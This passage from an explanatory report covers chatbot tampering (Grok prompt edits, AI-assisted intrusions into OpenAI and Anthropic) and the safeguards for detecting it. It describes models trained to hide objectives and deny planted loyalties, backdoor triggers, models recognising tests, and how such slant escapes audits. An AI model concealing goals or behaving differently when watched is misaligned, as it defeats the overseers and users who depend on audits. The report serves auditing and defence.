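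Monitoring did not lead to a quick fix either. Anyone on X could see the July posts, yet the update stayed live for 16 hours, apparently longer than the May change. xAI may have noticed sooner and needed time to find the cause. Outsiders helped expose all three incidents because they could see Grok's replies or its prompt. If a chatbot's conversations were private and its prompt secret, detecting such changes would depend much more on the company's own monitoring.

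### Intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic

As far as xAI has disclosed, all the changes to Grok came from inside the company. In 2026, outside security researchers got into the systems of two larger developers while taking part in programmes that invite people to look for weaknesses.

The researchers who got into OpenAI work for Hacktron, which CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes as a small firm in India. 中新经纬's *外媒曝：黑客用Anthropic的Claude入侵了OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese article based on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, says that in July they used Anthropic's Claude to exploit a flaw in the service that hosts OpenAI's discussion forum. There they found login credentials that also worked on ChatGPT, some of them belonging to OpenAI employees. Through an employee's account they could read files in a private store of OpenAI's software. People familiar with the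 company said this store held valuable algorithms but probably no model weights.

The researchers used the chatbot to propose a change to one document in the store, but the proposal was not accepted. They stopped once they realised how sensitive the material was. OpenAI said it had found only "limited" reading of its private code and related records. It paid the team $6,500.

Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic became public in October and caused a bigger argument. Former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had founded Cathedral months earlier. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the startup's AI agents got in through ordinary business software from other companies. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal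 messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some business contacts and basic account records. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which relays the Washington Post, reports Anthropic's other statements. The company said that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. It said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also said that it found no sign that anyone else had used the same weaknesses, and that the researchers never reached customers' conversations, Claude's replies, or the code or weights of its AI systems.

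The two companies mostly disagree about what the intrusion means. Cathedral called it a wake-up call, saying weak office software could endanger even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications, broken some of the programme's rules and failed to disclose everything it did. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

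Cathedral and Anthropic both have reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells security tools and has federal contracts, while Anthropic has to reassure customers and has clashed with the administration over military uses of its models. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft for the Post. He thought the problem was real and common to many companies, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

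Also in October, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in a conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that somebody found the device on 30 September, plugged into the back of a television. The engineer is charged with trying to intercept conversations, and the criminal complaint doesn't explain what he might have wanted to do with them. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customers' data.

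Neither October case is known to have reached model weights or altered a chatbot's answers.

### What an intruder would need

Reading a company's files and changing its chatbot require different permissions. Hacktron's researchers could read OpenAI's code, but their proposed edit had no effect because it was not accepted. To alter answers through the system prompt, an intruder would need permission to change the live version, or would have to trick or control someone who has it. The edit would also have to pass any second approval and escape the notice of colleagues who check the records. xAI's experience in February suggests that these obstacles can be very easy to overcome.

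Altering a chatbot's weights would be much harder than altering its instructions. An intruder would have to get hold of the model files, retrain the model, and replace the version that the company was serving to users. Copying the weights would be a serious theft, but it wouldn't change the original chatbot. The thief could run an altered copy elsewhere, and would then have to persuade people to use it.

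Salary records and office chat give no direct control over a chatbot's answers, but they could help an intruder find out who approves changes and write that person a convincing message. Anthropic's list of what Cathedral did not reach is therefore only partly reassuring. A recording of a private meeting might be useful in the same way. Nobody has reported that this happened in either case.

### When the owner makes the change

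Companies can defend themselves against theft because everyone involved agrees on what counts as a breach. Security software looks for unauthorized use of files, employees have reason to report a thief, and the police will help, as they did at OpenAI. An owner who wants to change a chatbot's answers doesn't need to break in. The request goes to the right team and the edit has the right approvals, so the records look routine. Access controls, which the next section discusses, can require two people to approve each change, but the owner can usually choose both of them.

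The description "unauthorised" also comes from the company. The February line would have affected users in the same way if a manager had approved it. Platformer notes that people have been asking since soon after Grok's launch whether Musk or his lieutenants meddle with its answers for political reasons. No public evidence shows that he ordered the February or May changes, but outsiders can't confirm that he didn't. His posts show that he has worked on the system prompt himself to change Grok's politics.

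That isn't necessarily an abuse. Somebody has to write the prompt, and Musk wrote in the same post that he was trying to avoid both a chatbot that sounds like Hitler and one he considers too left-wing. The February line comes close to misuse under Ball and Hackemann's test, whoever approved it, because it protected the owner and a political ally and few users would have known to look for it. The line about politically incorrect claims is harder to judge because xAI published it.

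Musk responded to the July incident by promising a better foundation model. If he is right that training caused the problem, training is the right place to fix it. But this would also move his choices from instructions that anybody can read to the selection of training data, where outsiders could detect them only as a pattern across many answers.

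## Audits and technical safeguards

A well-designed test can detect slant that training has caused across a model's answers, but explaining it usually requires access to the model, its training data and the company's records. Other safeguards are meant to prevent secret changes or make them hard to hide.

### Asking the same question twice

In paired testing, an auditor asks a chatbot two versions of a question that differ in only one respect, such as the government named or the language used. The auditor might request a satirical poem about the king of Thailand and then one about the king of Britain. Because a chatbot's answers vary, a single refusal could be due to chance, so the auditor repeats the test with many questions and compares the refusal rates.

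Suppose an auditor finds the rates that the Oversight Board reported for flyers and poems, 14% for freer places and 34% for restrictive ones. Whether the gap means anything depends on its standard error, which is how much the gap would typically vary by chance if somebody repeated the test. With n answers in each group, the standard error is

√[(0.14 × 0.86 + 0.34 × 0.66) ÷ n].

With 100 answers in each group, the standard error is 5.9 percentage points, so the 20-point gap is about 3.4 standard errors. If the model treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tests. With only 25 answers in each group, the standard error doubles to 11.7 points, so the same gap is 1.7 standard errors, and chance would produce one that large about 9% of the time.

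Researchers usually want a gap of at least two standard errors, which here would take about 35 answers in each group. Smaller gaps need much bigger samples. With rates of 14% and 19%, the auditor would need about 440 answers in each group.

These calculations assume that every answer is independent, but repeats of the same question aren't. If the 100 answers came from 20 questions asked five times each, and the model always handled a given question the same way, the auditor would have only 20 independent results in each group. The gap would then be 1.5 standard errors. The Oversight Board, which asked everything five times, analysed its results with mixed models, a statistical method that can account for repeated questions.

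A small gap doesn't prove equal treatment either. The Board requested 200 flyers and poems from each model for each group. For GPT-5.2, which refused requests for both groups at nearly the same rate, two standard errors are about 8 percentage points, so the test could have missed a real gap of that size.

The choice of pairs matters as much as the arithmetic. Thailand and Britain differ in many ways besides their speech laws, so a better comparison changes only the place names in an otherwise identical request, as the petition experiment with Chinese models did. Ideally, the people scoring the answers shouldn't know which group each answer belongs to, though that is impossible when the poem names the king. Software makes large samples practical. Greene and Shapiro used it to automate their audit of Kremlin narratives, and with partners they also found that every major commercial model did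 much worse on questions about voting in the 2026 American election when the questions were in Spanish.

### What the answers can't reveal

Even a large, carefully measured difference in chatbots' answers doesn't show what caused it. The same refusal could come from training text, a cautious rater, a filter or a government's request. Establishing intent requires documents or witnesses.

Output tests are also poor at finding behaviour that depends on an unknown trigger. If a chatbot gives acceptable answers to 300 questions about a subject, the auditor can be about 95% confident that it would give unacceptable answers to fewer than 1% of similar questions. But the test would miss a fault that appears only after a phrase that none of the questions contains.

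A trigger can also be a situation instead of a phrase. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied models covertly loyal to one politician. They found that questioning the models revealed nothing unless the auditors knew whom the models favoured, and usually failed even then. Screening the training data did flag suspicious examples.

### Searching for a hidden objective

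In 2025 Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an objective deliberately hidden in a model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the design. One team trained a model to exploit known biases in the scoring model used in post-training, then trained it not to reveal that it did so. Other teams, who did not know the objective, investigated the model by testing its behaviour, examining its internal calculations and analysing its training data.

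*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four investigating teams succeeded. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. Four teams are too few to estimate reliably how much that access matters, but Anthropic has since repeated the exercise many times with AI agents in place of human auditors, and training data helped the agents too.

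In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), a single agent won an auditing game 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents at once and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Searching the training data and examining the model's internals were both essential to winning.

Because an outside auditor may never see the training data, the most direct follow-up, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), did without it. The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe the target model's internal calculations in words, and another copy to reconstruct the calculations from the description. A description scored higher when the reconstruction was closer to the original.

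| Who investigated | Access | Found the hidden objective |
|---|---|---|
| Three human teams, 2025 | Model and samples of training data | All three |
| One human team, 2025 | No training data | No |
| AI agent, July 2025 | Conversation, training data and internal calculations | 13% alone, 42% pooled |
| Auditor with earlier tools, May 2026 | Internal calculations, no training data | Under 3% |
| Auditor with the new tool, May 2026 | Internal calculations, no training data | 12% to 15% |

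The new tool is a real improvement but still misses the hidden objective most of the time. It is also expensive and sometimes produces made-up details, which are hard to check when they concern the model's reasoning. The test model was easy to audit in some respects because its objective produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, while a model that slightly favoured one government would show fewer signs of its bias.

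The tool also found signs that Claude had recognised a test on 26% of the problems in a common programming benchmark. Such signs appeared in under 1% of real conversations. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, an audit may not show how it behaves with ordinary users.

*AuditBench* is more relevant to politics because it covers 14 hidden behaviours, which the researchers planted in 56 models trained not to admit to them. One was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was scepticism about AI regulation that appeared only when users discussed specific laws. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

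The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations when it could only converse with the model, and in 58% with the best tool. That tool used a helper model to write many varied fragments of text for the suspect model to continue outside the usual chat format, something public chatbots don't normally allow. Tools that examined the model's internals generally helped less, with some exceptions. For example, in one version of the model that was sceptical of regulation, conversation alone exposed the behaviour in one of 16 attempts, while one of the internal tools exposed it in eight. For the models that were hardest to audit, the agent's success rate averaged 22% across all tools.

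In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of models with planted behaviours to train a small add-on to make a model report what it had learned. An agent using the add-on scored 59% on *AuditBench*. They compare this with 53% for the next-best method, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for theirs, so the improvement may be very small. On a copy of the 2025 model, the add-on revealed 16 of 52 odd habits but never the objective behind them.

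These success rates are too low for a clean audit to settle much. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden loyalty, and that an audit finds such a loyalty 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance is still

0.10 × 0.42 ÷ (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%.

Audits in practice could be more or less successful. The agent was allowed ten guesses, which is generous, and the researchers planted the behaviours through brief extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a slant spread throughout training. But a human team with the training data might do much better than the agent.

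### Detecting backdoors

The 2025 auditors looked for an objective that influenced many answers, but a backdoor may influence none until somebody uses its trigger. IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research organisation, began a programme on this problem in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods.

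One method of detecting a backdoor is to search a model's weights for statistical oddities. This is fast, but the signs are hard to find in large models. The other is to work backwards to find an input that triggers the hidden behaviour. This did best as the programme's models grew, but it takes a lot of computing. Both methods become impractical for today's largest language models, because they accept an enormous range of inputs and the trigger could be an idea or the course of a conversation.

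The programme also found "natural" backdoors, which nobody planted. A model may learn a false shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit it much like a deliberate backdoor. So finding a trigger doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model. Researchers also can't reliably remove a known backdoor without damaging the model or leaving part of the weakness behind.

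Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a more practical scanner for open-weight models. It relies on three signs. A trigger tends to dominate the model's processing and make its output less random, poisoned models tend to reproduce the text used to poison them, and a fragment of the trigger often works as well as the whole. The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, then checks pieces of it for signs of a trigger. Microsoft tested it on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights and reports few false alarms.

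The scanner needs access to a model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT or Claude, although OpenAI and Anthropic could use something similar. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. The backdoor in the 250-document study made output more random, so it might be harder to find.

A test of the scanner's premise also gave discouraging results. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) planted a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter, then had the model produce 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor. The test covered a single model and only the scanner's first step. But political triggers would probably resemble this one, since people who ask about a banned party use many different words rather than a secret password.

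### Controls inside the company

Hidden changes are hard to find afterwards, so Reese and colleagues recommend combining several defences, including sourcing data carefully and checking where a model came from.

A record of training data would ideally state where each document came from, when the developer collected it, and how the developer filtered and edited it. If auditors later found a slant, they could trace the documents that might have caused it. Parts of such a system are already in use. Six of the ten image datasets that Carlini and colleagues warned about added checks that reveal altered files, and Chinese inspectors can demand an account of a developer's sources. No leading chatbot has a complete public record. Records also can't establish whether a document is honest. For example, an accurate entry for a Wikipedia page wouldn't show that the page relied on the Pravda network.

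Software teams ordinarily require a second person to approve changes. For a chatbot, this rule would need to cover the system prompt, filters, retrieval settings and weights. Software would have to enforce it, since somebody got around xAI's review process. The second person should also see the full set of instructions that the model will receive, not just the edited part. Most developers do not disclose how strictly they apply such rules.

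A tamper-evident log makes it harder to hide a change after the fact. It uses hashes, which are short codes calculated from data. If anybody alters the data, the code no longer matches. Each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so rewriting Tuesday's entry breaks its link to Wednesday's. If the company regularly sends the latest hash to an outsider, it can't secretly rebuild the whole log either. Web browsers already rely on similar public logs to expose fraudulent website certificates. For chatbots, a log that outsiders can check is mainly a proposal, and it would record only changes that went through the logged system.

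At least some protection of model weights is already in use. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it announced that access to its model weights required two people's authorisation and that it had begun limiting how much data could leave its systems. These limits mainly prevent theft. To prevent alteration, a company also has to restrict who can replace the files that its chatbot runs on. None of this stops an owner who has authority over everyone involved, but requiring several approvals and keeping a permanent record would at least ensure that other people knew what was done.

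### Proving which model is answering

An audit is of little use to the public if the company then serves a different model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compare its hash with the auditor's. People who use a chatbot over the internet receive only text, so they would need other evidence that it came from the audited model.

Researchers have studied this problem mostly because a provider could save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found no software test that works reliably against a determined provider. Statistical tests become much weaker when a provider substitutes another model for only some requests, chosen at random. A provider that recognises well-known test questions can also answer those with the genuine model. If an altered model answered 2% of requests, an auditor who collected 100 answers would expect only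 two to come from it. A general test could miss the altered model entirely if the provider used it only in one country or for questions about one president.

Audits can also raise false alarms. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that an honest provider may run the advertised model with different settings from the auditor's, so a test that compares it with a single reference copy can mistake a legitimate choice for fraud. The paper's method allows for such differences, but the auditor needs the model's weights for comparison.

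Trusted execution environments can provide stronger evidence. These are protected areas of a processor that can produce a signed statement of what code and weights they are running. An auditor could publish the hash of the approved model, and a user's device could check that the statement matches it. The hardware exists, but the provider must use it and offer the statements, and outsiders must be able to inspect enough of the software to know what the hash represents.

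*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a related scheme for proprietary models. The provider would record intermediate steps of the calculation behind each answer, along with their hashes. A client could then choose some steps, repeat them inside protected hardware and look for mismatches.

Either method would show only that the right model was running. That model could still be slanted, and the company could change the system prompt or the pages the chatbot retrieves without changing the model. The evidence would have to cover the prompt and the retrieved pages too. Publishing a prompt, as xAI does, doesn't by itself show that the chatbot is using it.

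### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these safeguards compulsory. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content. A summary could show that a developer relied heavily on certain sources, but it probably wouldn't reveal 250 poisoned documents among billions.

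Article 55 adds duties for models that pose a "systemic risk", chiefly the most powerful ones. Their developers must test them, including with deliberate attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the infrastructure they run on. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the European Commission can now demand documents and access to models, order corrections, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

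The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed some of the EU AI Act's dates in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, and *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, list the new dates.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Articles 53 and 55, for newly released models |
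| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to investigate and fine developers of these models; chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Systems already on the market before August 2026 must mark the content they generate as artificial |
| 2 August 2027 | Articles 53 and 55, for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed "high-risk" uses, including protection against data poisoning |
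| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Article 15 of the Act explicitly requires safeguards against data poisoning, but only for high-risk systems. Those include systems intended to influence how people vote, but would not normally include a general chatbot that only answers questions about an election. The chatbot's developer may still have to address poisoning as a security or systemic risk. The Act does not require chatbots to be politically neutral, and labelling an answer as AI-generated doesn't show who influenced it.

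The Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for most systems whose developer also built the underlying model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. This prevents 27 national regulators from investigating the same chatbot, but makes the quality of supervision depend heavily on one office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that called the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

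### Who should audit when a government is a suspect

A government agency can be a good auditor if the suspect is a seller, an intruder or a foreign propagandist. It has legal powers that a university lacks, and it doesn't need to please the developer. But an agency can't credibly clear its own government of pressuring a company. In China, the regulator's audits help to enforce censorship. Democracies have conflicts of interest too. The US Energy Department judges whether its contractors' models are neutral, and the European Commission can order a developer to reduce risks that include effects on public debate. Either could have good reasons to intervene, but somebody else should check the result.

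A private auditor may have a different conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to be free of both commercial and political influence. They propose that auditors disclose financial ties, use standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait for a set period before moving between auditing and industry. They also want research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of the group work for organisations that assess AI models and would benefit from more auditing.

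Their plan has a weakness when the government itself is suspected of interference. A non-profit body would supervise the auditors, and a government would give final approval to its standards. That approval would give the body authority, but a government could use it to stop audits from checking for political pressure. Deliberate political slant also fits awkwardly into their four categories of risk, which are misuse by others, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction. An owner's secret instruction is intended, and the company wouldn't consider it a security breach.

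Audits would be safer if auditors in several countries ran the same tests, under an agreement that no single government or company could stop publication. They could keep some questions secret until afterwards so that developers couldn't prepare for them. Universities and civil society groups can do much of this without special permission, and if their results differ from those of an official audit, that is a reason to look more closely.

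The access auditors need depends on what they want to establish:

- **Whether answers lean:** the exact version of the model that the public uses, permission to ask thousands of questions, and a way to switch search and filters on or off
- **What causes the lean:** older versions of the model, its weights, training data, post-training guidelines and system prompts
- **Who wanted it:** change logs, interviews with staff, and records of contact with governments, including the informal requests that companies' published reports leave out

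Brundage and colleagues recommend similarly deep access. To protect trade secrets, they suggest measures such as letting only a few auditors see certain records on the company's premises. They describe four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. The top two aren't feasible yet, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

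The update that caused Grok's antisemitic posts was live for 16 hours, so an annual inspection would almost certainly have missed it. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining occasional deep audits with reviews after major changes and continuous automated checks. Asking a fixed set of paired questions every hour from several countries would be a cheap way to start.

| Safeguard | Status | Would probably catch | Would probably miss |
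|---|---|---|---|
| Paired testing | In use | Broad slant or uneven refusals, whatever the cause | Intent, unknown triggers, slant that affects both versions equally |
| Search for hidden objectives | In use at Anthropic; most evidence comes from planted objectives | Some hidden loyalties, especially if auditors have the training data | Subtle or narrow loyalties; changes to prompts or retrieval |
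| Backdoor scanning | Early tools for open-weight models | Fixed triggers with fixed responses | Triggers based on a topic or situation; ordinary slant |
| Training data records and screening | Partly in use | Altered files, known propaganda sites, obvious poison | Plausible falsehoods from trusted sites; pages retrieved later |
| Approval by two people | Common for software; coverage of chatbots unclear | One employee or intruder changing a prompt or model | Changes that the owner orders or both people support |
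| Tamper-evident log | In use elsewhere; mainly proposed for chatbots | Attempts to erase or backdate a recorded change | Changes outside the logged system; false reasons in the log |
| Protection of weights | Partly in use; EU law requires security for the most powerful models | Theft or replacement of the model by an intruder | Poisoned data, prompt changes, an authorised retraining |
| Proof of the model served | Hardware exists; schemes for chatbots are mainly proposed | Secret substitution of another model | Slant already in the audited model; any component the proof leaves out |
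| Published system prompts | In use at some developers | Slanted instructions in the published text | Unpublished instructions; slant from training |
| Reports of government requests | In use for user data; rare for changes to answers | Formal demands that the company may disclose | Hints, secret orders, changes made in anticipation |
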